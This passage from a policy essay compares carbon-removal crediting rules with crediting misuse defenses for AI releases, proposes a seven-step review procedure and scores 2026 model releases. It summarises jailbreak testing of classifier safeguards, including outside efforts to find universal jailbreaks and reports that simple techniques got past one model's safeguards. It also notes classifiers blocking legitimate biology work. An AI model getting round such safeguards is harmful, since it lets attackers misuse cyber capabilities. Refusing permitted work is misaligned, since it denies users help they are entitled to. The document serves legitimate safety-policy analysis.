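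For AI, credit after delivery means a defense starts to count on the day it passes a test. Funding for the defense can and should start earlier. A developer that publishes a model in January because it has agreed to pay for patching in June would make the same mistake as a government that sells emission allowances before it has the carbon removals to back them.

### Capture-ready power plants, and why a promise needs a penalty

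Governments gave "capture-ready" power plants credit for preparation alone. A 2009 EU directive required builders of new combustion plants of 300 megawatts or more to assess whether suitable storage sites existed, whether transporting the carbon dioxide to them was feasible, and whether capture equipment could be added later at a reasonable cost. If all the answers were yes, the builder had to leave space for the equipment. A builder who concluded that capture would be uneconomic could still get a permit without leaving the space.

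Britain was somewhat stricter. Developers had to show that capture was likely to become affordable during the plant's lifetime, and had to keep the land free. But neither the EU nor Britain set a date for a capture-ready plant to start capturing.

In 2009, the British government announced that new coal plants would have to capture some of their carbon from the start. Companies then built none of the coal plants they had proposed, although the recession was partly responsible. New gas plants only had to be ready for capture, and companies built several. As of 2026, none of those plants captures carbon dioxide on a commercial scale.

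A capture-ready coal plant at Maasvlakte, near Rotterdam, came closer. A project called ROAD was meant to capture about 1.1 million tonnes of CO2 a year from roughly a quarter of the plant's exhaust gas, and the EU and the Dutch government had promised it up to €330 million. The companies behind the project withdrew in 2017, when an allowance cost only about €5, and the plant went on burning coal.

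Coal units did not have to be capture-ready to capture carbon later. The first two to do so on a large scale, in Saskatchewan and Texas, were decades old and had never been approved as capture-ready. Leaving space for equipment is a cheap and sensible precaution, but it cuts no emissions by itself.

A promise is easier to check if it comes with a named party, money and a deadline. ROAD had all three, but its owners could give up the capture project and keep the power plant. There needed to be a penalty for not delivering. The Commission's 2026 proposal includes such a penalty in its plan for an Industrial Decarbonisation Bank, which would support cleaner factories. According to ICAP, companies would face strict deadlines and have to provide completion bonds, financial guarantees they would forfeit if they didn't finish. Höglund and colleagues also want countries to agree now on who will be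 responsible for future removals, because a country that doesn't know what it will owe has less reason to cut emissions today.

A promise to patch software faster earns no credit until the patches are working, however specific it is. "The industry will patch faster" doesn't identify who is responsible. A better promise would name the software vendor writing the patches and the hospital association installing them, with a budget, a deadline and a sum that each loses by missing it. These details give reviewers something to check and the people responsible a reason to finish.

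### Like-for-like matching

Under the like-for-like principle, as Höglund and colleagues describe it, a removal has to match an emission both in its effect on warming and in how long the carbon stays stored. Carbon from a cleared forest can go into a new forest, but carbon from fossil fuels has to go back into permanent storage. An oil company therefore can't cancel its emissions by buying forest carbon credits, because the carbon in oil would have stayed underground for millions of years, while a forest may burn next summer.

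Like-for-like matching also makes it more expensive to replace emissions cuts with removal. If permanent removal cost $200 a tonne, canceling the emissions from a liter of gasoline would cost about 50 cents. With forest credits at $10 a tonne, it would cost less than 3 cents. Höglund and colleagues warn that many drivers might pay even the 50 cents and put off buying an electric car, so matching only reduces the temptation to delay cuts.

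The Commission's proposal partly follows the principle. It would limit purchases to removals that store carbon permanently, and it leaves forests and farmland for a later review. But it requires only that international credits be of "high quality and high integrity", with the details to follow. Carbon Gap points out that most international credits traded today represent reduced or avoided emissions rather than removals.

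A misuse defense should count toward a release only if it stops the attacks that the model makes easier and lasts as long as the danger does. DNA screening, for example, earns no credit against phishing. A software patch permanently fixes a flaw on every machine that installs it, but a government-funded emergency team for hospitals lasts only as long as its budget. A team with two years of funding could count toward a hosted release that is reviewed every year, but not toward publishing the model's weights, because copies will still exist after the money runs out.

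### Reserves against failure

California lets companies cover some of their emissions with forest credits, and promises that the carbon will stay stored for 100 years. Since some forests will burn, each project puts a share of its credits into a shared reserve called a buffer pool. When a fire destroys a project's trees, the state cancels credits from the pool to cover the loss.

In 2022, Grayson Badgley of the nonprofit CarbonPlan and several colleagues compared the pool with the losses from past fires. In less than ten years, wildfires had used up nearly a fifth of the pool, which was at least 95% of what projects had contributed to cover fire for the entire century. The pool still had credits meant for other dangers, such as disease, but the researchers calculated that a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for disease and insects.

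The pool's designers set contributions too low for a warming climate. A pool also works best when losses are independent, but a single drought can dry out forests across the American West.

The 10 million extra allowances in the Commission's proposal are also a reserve, but they protect only against high prices and would not help if the sellers of removal failed to deliver.

An AI reviewer can keep a reserve by leaving a margin below the risk threshold. Suppose tests suggest that patching will halve attackers' success against hospitals, but the actual reduction is only 40%. The model's uplift is then $120 million instead of $100 million, which exceeds a $100 million limit. If the reviewer had accepted only releases with an estimated uplift of $80 million or less, the same error would have raised the uplift to at most $96 million, still within the limit. Spare capacity in emergency teams is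 another kind of reserve. A flood of new flaws that overwhelms every hospital at once could exhaust either reserve, so a reviewer should size the reserve for a bad month rather than an average one.

### Counting a defense only once

The Commission would cancel each unit of removal it bought so that no company could use it again. A company that captured carbon from its own use of biomass could count the removal against its fossil emissions. The Commission would then buy that much less removal and cancel the same number of extra allowances.

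The Lancaster researchers acknowledge that separate targets make double counting harder to prevent. Bioenergy with carbon capture, for example, can both replace a coal plant and remove carbon from the air, so the same project could count toward both targets. They think careful accounting could solve this, though it would not be politically easy.

For AI, the ban should cover only defenses that can run out, such as emergency teams, not software patches. Developers who rely on a limited defense should report how much of it they expect their release to use, and someone, perhaps a regulator, should add up the claims.

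The same double-counting problem can arise inside an AI company. A developer that builds a tool to spot AI-written phishing emails could count it as a safeguard in its risk estimate and again as progress toward its goal for building defenses. The second count is harmless as a record of work done, as long as it doesn't excuse the developer from the patching it promised.

### The procedure in order

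These rules can form a single procedure for reviewing a release. The order of the steps matters because each one limits what a developer can claim in the next.

1. **Judge the release without promised defenses.** Estimate the risk using only the defenses that work now, and set the threshold without the others too. If the release passes, it doesn't need the promises. If it fails, the developer can wait, restrict access, or give the model to defenders first.

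2. **List the promises separately.** For each one, record who will deliver it, with what money, by what date, and what they lose if they don't. The list has no effect on the risk estimate. It is useful for planning the next review, and it prevents a promise from slipping unnoticed into a phrase like "society is becoming more resilient".

3. **Verify delivery by test.** A press release about a patching program is not a test. Someone independent of the developer could check 100 hospitals chosen at random. If all of them had installed the patches, the tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all hospitals were unprotected. In a country with 5,000 hospitals, though, that could still be almost 150 targets, and attackers will look for them. The tester should therefore also check the hospitals most likely to be behind, such as small rural ones.

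4. **Match the defense to the threat.** Check that it stops the kind of attack the model makes easier, in the places where attackers can use the model, and for as long as they will have it.

5. **Check who else relies on it.** If the defense can run out, add up the demand from every developer counting on it, and give credit only for the capacity that is left.

6. **Set an expiry date.** Under the EU's certification rules, carbon counts as stored only while someone monitors it and is liable for leaks. Credit for a misuse defense should also lapse unless someone tests the defense again. Models' cyber capabilities are growing so fast that a year-old test of a hospital network would say little about current attacks. For cyber defenses, credit might last three or four months, or until a clearly more capable model appears.

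7. **Fix what happens if the defense fails.** Decide before the release what event will count as failure, who will declare it, and what the developer must then do. For a hosted model, that could mean limiting access to verified defenders within 48 hours. The response should be automatic, because by then the company will have customers who depend on the model and will find reasons to wait.

Steps 6 and 7 are needed because a defense that passes its test can still fail months later. An emergency team can lose its funding, or attackers can find a way around a filter.

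### Releases that nobody can undo

The Commission's proposal includes a good example of a planned response to failure, though for international credits rather than removals. The Commission has to report on the credit market by the end of January 2033. If good and affordable credits aren't available, the number of allowances will fall by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%, so companies will have to cut more emissions at home. This works because the Commission checks the market before companies start using the extra allowances, rather than in 2040, when the carbon would already be in the air.

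No such response exists for removals. The Commission has to report on their progress by the end of 2034, but nothing happens automatically if they are late. Carbon Gap wants the Commission to have the power to tighten the cap in that case. It also objects to a clause that would return allowances to the general supply if the Commission had not auctioned them for removals by the end of 2040. Carbon Gap thinks this clause could release up to 250 million allowances without matching removals.

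Publishing a model's weights is like letting companies emit carbon first and checking the removals afterward. If the defense fails, the developer can pay for emergency help, warn likely victims, and hold back its next model. A bond paid before the release could fund some of this. But these measures can't recall the published copies, so step 7 has almost no effect once the weights are out.

Step 6 doesn't work for published weights either. When the credit for a hosted model expires, the developer has to renew it or restrict access, but a developer can't restrict access to weights it has already published. The decision to publish therefore has to rest on defenses that already work and will probably keep working for as long as the model is useful to attackers. Few defenses outside the model meet that standard, apart from patches that almost everyone has installed.

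A developer can avoid part of the problem by hosting the model first. If the defenses pass several tests in a row during that period, reviewers will have much better evidence when they decide whether to publish the weights. Hosting first takes some time and gives up some of the benefits of openness, but the company can still withdraw the model while the defenses are least proven.

### How if-then commitments compare

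AI companies already use rules that resemble parts of this procedure. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment published an introduction to these rules, which it called "if-then commitments". A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delaying development or release if the protections aren't ready.

In the main example, the trigger is a model whose advice on making a chemical or biological weapon can give perhaps a 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe to someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting this advice, and must secure the weights so that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. If it can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it. Because tests are imperfect, the developer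 can leave a margin by acting when a model comes close to the trigger.

Like step 1, an if-then commitment therefore gives no credit for protections that are only planned. People can also agree to one without agreeing on when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive.

But the protections in the example are under developers' control, such as training a model to refuse requests. Defenses run by other people are less visible in it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the risk also depends on society's preparedness, and that strict enough controls on DNA synthesis might make such weapons infeasible even with expert advice. If the controls work, a company could reasonably move its trigger. The Carnegie Endowment doesn't explain what to do when the controls are only planned. Steps 2 to 6 are meant to cover that case.

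If-then commitments may also include an escape clause, which lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. The Carnegie Endowment suggested such clauses for early, voluntary commitments, but expected that regulation would eventually have to replace voluntary promises. Anthropic's 2026 retreat from its earlier commitment to pause supports that caution about voluntary promises. A commitment that a company can rewrite is a kind of promised defense, and the procedure above has the same weakness if nobody outside the company enforces it.

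The Carnegie Endowment considers a simple rule barring developers from publishing the weights of a model with the trigger capability. It does not decide whether that rule would be right, since published models can bring large benefits. It suggests that some risks could justify better security for closed models but not a ban on open ones. The procedure is a little more flexible than a ban because it would allow publication once lasting defenses had passed their tests.

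### Whether strict rules discourage defenses

Developers could object that if a defense earns no credit until it works, they have no reason to help build it. Carbon removal companies face a similar difficulty. Höglund and colleagues report that these companies build new capacity largely by selling removal credits in advance. The Lancaster researchers accepted that oil companies might invest less in removal if they couldn't use it to offset their emissions.

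Höglund and colleagues use the term "removal deterrence" for the danger that fear of mitigation deterrence will hold back removal itself. The AI equivalent would be a government cutting its hospital security program because reviewers refuse to count it, shortly before a rival publishes a dangerous model anyway.

Strict rules, unlike generous ones, give a company a financial incentive to get promised defenses in place sooner. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million a month from a model that it can't release until hospitals have better patching. Speeding up the patching by a month is then worth $50 million to the company. If reviewers had accepted the promise of patching, the company would already be selling the model and would gain little by helping the hospitals. The Carnegie Endowment similarly hopes that developers will compete to improve their own safeguards if they can't release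 powerful models without them.

The incentive to pay for a defense is weaker when several companies are waiting for it. If five developers can all release their models once the hospitals are safe, each may hope that another will pay. Strict crediting can't solve this, and generous crediting would let all five release without paying. Governments could instead require every developer of powerful models to contribute to defenses, whether or not it has a release waiting. That would be a separate target, like the one the Lancaster researchers proposed for carbon removal.

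Buyers can also encourage a defense without crediting it in advance. Grey (2026), in *What the EU ETS proposal means for carbon removal*, calls the Commission's plan to buy 250 million tonnes the biggest demand signal the industry has had. The industry is enthusiastic about the promise to buy, which the Commission could have made without first issuing the extra allowances if it had found the money elsewhere. But Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, a paper from a German foreign policy institute, conclude that the proposal offers too little incentive to expand the technology.

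Payment on delivery can be too harsh for people doing defensive work. A large security company can wait a year to be paid, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program probably can't, and a small hospital may need a grant before it can hire anyone. Funders should pay such people in advance and in stages, and accept that some of the money will achieve nothing. If a patching grant fails, the funder loses the money, and hospitals are also exposed if a developer has already published a model because of that grant.

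## Applying the rules to releases of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and Z.AI each gave selected defenders a model with strong hacking skills before making it widely available. Anthropic gave them nine weeks before releasing a hosted version with safeguards, while Z.AI gave them less than two weeks before publishing the weights. A release's score on the seven-step procedure shows how much it relied on unfinished defenses. Neither company had agreed to the procedure, so a poor score doesn't mean that either broke a promise.

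### What Glasswing was meant to deliver

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was concerned Mythos would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and the project is meant to give defenders a head start.

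The roughly 50 partners could fix their own products. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, but for those it could mostly just report what it found. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to write the fixes.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, reports that the partners made quick progress. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

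Open-source software was patched much more slowly. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, presumably not counting the flaws still unpatched. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws it had not yet reported.

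### Flaws found and flaws patched

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of open-source flaws on a public dashboard. The count includes flaws of every severity but leaves out the partners' own code. Openwall (2026), a site for discussing open-source security, has a copy of the May figures.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
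| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled because Anthropic reported new flaws much faster than maintainers fixed old ones.

The software industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before it makes a flaw public, and Anthropic follows that convention. By November, all 1,596 flaws in the May count were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, 967 of the flaws, about three in five, would still have had no known patch.

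Anthropic sent most of the early reports without an outside check, so some of the 967 were probably never real flaws. But when outside security firms check the models' findings, they confirm 94% of them, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those fixes.

The reported flaws are also only part of the total. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had reported after such a review, although some of those were already known or not worth fixing. VulnCheck, a security company, examined the dashboard when it listed 421 patched flaws and found 18 that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck expects this to happen more often as findings age, which would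 mean several people spending time on the same flaw.

The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not users have installed it.

Faster patching can also cause problems. In May, Anthropic advised network operators to spend less time testing patches before installing them. That closes holes sooner, but shorter tests may miss patches that break something else. The dashboard doesn't record crashes or withdrawn patches, so anyone who uses it to give credit for faster patching will count the benefit but not this harm. Maintainers already have another problem: carelessly written or used AI tools have flooded them with poor bug reports on top of the good ones.

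### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

In April, Anthropic set a condition for releasing Mythos to the public: it would first develop safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It did not require the patching to be finished. On June 9, Anthropic announced that the safeguards were ready and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

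Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also check for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Distillation matters for misuse because the competing model might have the same skills but no safeguards.

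The launch announcement mentions Glasswing's work as an example of the good such models can do, but not as evidence that the risk had fallen. That was sensible, because two and a half weeks earlier only 6% of the reported open-source flaws had a known patch, so the project could hardly have justified a public release.

Anthropic had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. One external partner tried harmful hacking requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and hopes to make them slow and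 expensive enough to develop that it can catch attackers first. To help catch them, it began retaining records of all traffic on these models for 30 days.

Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless work.

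On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the company had "yet to develop" the robust safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, the company declared them robust enough. Both statements may have been true, if the last tests finished in between. A reviewer should ask for the dates of those tests, because the safeguards went from a promised defense to a working one during that week.

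The June 2 post also announced about 150 new Glasswing partners, including organizations in power, water and healthcare. They had at most a week with Mythos before Fable 5 came out. That short head start does little harm if Fable 5's safeguards hold, but it would have left those organizations almost no time to prepare if the safeguards had failed.

Soon after the launch, the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to both models, then later restored it. AI Futures Notes counts this among the worrying delays. Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic was able to withdraw a popular hosted model at short notice.

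### Z.AI's two weeks

On August 14, Axios reported that Z.AI would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. The company had trained the model to find software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Z.AI's own test results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

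Z.AI writes in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A developer surprised by what its model can do has had little chance to arrange defenses.

Two defenses were supposed to help. Z.AI would improve the model's safeguards, and software maintainers would fix flaws that GLM models found. Z.AI said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It called this an "open shield".

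According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, so this is partly the company's own account. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to August 25, three days before the company's deadline.

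It is unclear whether Z.AI was waiting for results or for time to pass. It published early, which suggests that it had a list of tasks and finished them. But it had announced a date before the evaluations were complete, which left little room to respond to a bad result. In tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques usually got past the resulting safeguards.

Eleven days was also too short for the maintainers. If they had needed two weeks to fix a flaw, the average for Glasswing's serious flaws, one reported on August 14 would have been fixed three days after the weights came out, and users would still have had to install the fix. The delay gave experts time to learn what the model could do but was too short for most people to protect themselves against it.

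Z.AI further weakened the delay by releasing the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of the main model were still due. Flash has less than half as many parameters as the main model. The DeepLearning.AI article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much the early release mattered.

The same article suggests that alarm about open models may exceed the threat. In July, American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but it weakens the case for releasing GLM-5.3. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so Z.AI could not easily argue that attackers could already download something as good.

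The release also came sooner than Anthropic had led defenders to expect. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 twelve weeks later. This was only one company, and its model was still behind at building attacks, but a hospital that had planned on six months to prepare would have had less than half that time.

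### Scoring the releases

The table lists Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview and its public release of Fable 5 as separate decisions because the two releases relied on different defenses.

| Step | Mythos Preview for selected defenders | Fable 5 for the public | GLM-5.3 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge without promised defenses | Pass: Anthropic kept the model from the public | Pass, if the safeguards were ready on June 9 | Doubtful: the model's safeguards were weak |
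| 2. List the promises | Mostly: named partners and a 90-day convention | Not needed | Partly: Z.AI offered to scan code |
| 3. Test delivery | Partly: a count of patches released, not installed | Mostly: outsiders tested the safeguards, some only briefly | Partly: outsiders tested the model, but patches had no time to spread |
| 4. Match defense to threat | Pass for software flaws | Pass while Anthropic hosts the model | Fail: users can remove the safeguards |
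| 5. Check who else relies on it | Fail: maintainers were overloaded | Not needed | Fail: many of the same maintainers |
| 6. Set an expiry date | Not needed for a limited trial | None in the launch announcement | Impossible |
| 7. Plan for failure | Anthropic can end access | Anthropic can end access, but announced no trigger | Nobody can recall the weights |

Under Glasswing's 90-day convention, Anthropic can publish the details of a flaw if the maintainer misses the deadline. Like a completion bond, this gives the maintainer a reason to finish, but publication exposes everyone who uses the software, so most of the harm from a missed deadline falls on people who made no promise.

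Both companies rely on maintainers whose time is limited. Z.AI's models found flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and Anthropic's dashboard also lists Linux flaws. A reviewer who credits the same volunteers' time to both releases counts it twice.

Z.AI's two-week delay also looks incomplete by the standards of the framework it helped write, because waiting isn't itself a mitigation. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for risks in a "yellow zone", which are tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the weights put mitigations in place.

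The Mythos case counts against the worry about mitigation deterrence. Anthropic expected better defenses and held the model back while people worked on them, and when it released the model widely, it relied mainly on safeguards it had already tested. But this is one case, and a favorable one. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and sells access to hosted models, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company that is behind and competes by publishing weights.

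Neither Anthropic nor anyone else can now point to Glasswing as a finished defense, since 4,458 reported flaws still had no known fix. A developer who argued for publishing a similar model in November because "defenders have had seven months" would be counting the time that had passed instead of the flaws that had been patched.

GLM-5.3 resembles the climate pattern more closely. Z.AI made an irreversible release and presented it as good for defenders, most of whom had not yet had time to benefit. But this does not establish deterrence, because there is no evidence that Z.AI would have waited longer or built stronger safeguards if it had not expected others to patch. The company may have thought that two weeks was enough, or that the benefits of an open model justified the risk as it stood.

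### What direct evidence would look like

Direct evidence of deterrence would be a record of a developer dropping a planned safeguard, or raising a risk threshold, and giving a future defense as the reason.

Suppose a release plan from March requires customers to prove their identity before using a model's hacking features. In April, software vendors announce a program to patch faster. The May version of the plan leaves out the identity checks, and the company explains in a memo that the patching will cover the risk by autumn. Without the memo, the order of events would prove little, because the company might have dropped the checks because customers complained or a rival had none. It would also help to know that engineers had already built the checks, since a company can't really drop a safeguard it was never going to finish.

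When a threshold changes, the record should include the old and new limits, the date, the reason, and the state of the defense on that date. If the patching already worked by then, the change would be an ordinary response to lower risk.

None of the public accounts of these releases describes such a swap. Anthropic's launch announcement and its two Glasswing updates don't cite a future outside defense as a reason to weaken a safeguard or raise a threshold, and neither do the Axios and DeepLearning.AI articles on GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence that no swap took place, because companies seldom publish early drafts of their release plans and have no reason to disclose a precaution they decided to skip.

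In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a precaution, its earlier commitment to pause. Its written explanation is a good example of the kind of record to look for. Anthropic gave competition as the reason, so the change is evidence that voluntary commitments can weaken, but not that promised defenses weaken them.

One sentence in the framework by Tse and colleagues could lead to deterrence. They write that when a community of users helps to identify threats to open models, this "may allow capability thresholds to be adjusted upward over time". Developers who raise a threshold after the community has shown that it can catch threats are responding to a working defense, but those who raise it because they expect the community to improve are relaxing a limit because of a promise. The rule that developers should judge resilience at the time of release supports raising the threshold only in the first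 case.

Fable 5 may soon provide a test of these rules. Anthropic hopes to narrow its classifiers because they block legitimate work, especially in biology. If it does so because the new classifiers are better at telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker, it will have relied on its own tested safeguard. But if it lets more biology requests through and states in writing that it did so because governments are about to require DNA screening, that would be mitigation deterrence of the kind climate researchers have described.

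An imagined offset would be much harder to find. An engineer who assumes that hospitals will soon patch faster may never propose a safeguard, so no early draft would contain it and no memo would record its removal. Developers could still produce useful evidence by writing each release plan twice, once assuming the promised defense will arrive and once assuming it won't. Climate modelers do something similar when they run the same model with and without carbon removal. If the first plan has weaker safeguards than the second, the difference measures how much protection the promise is replacing.
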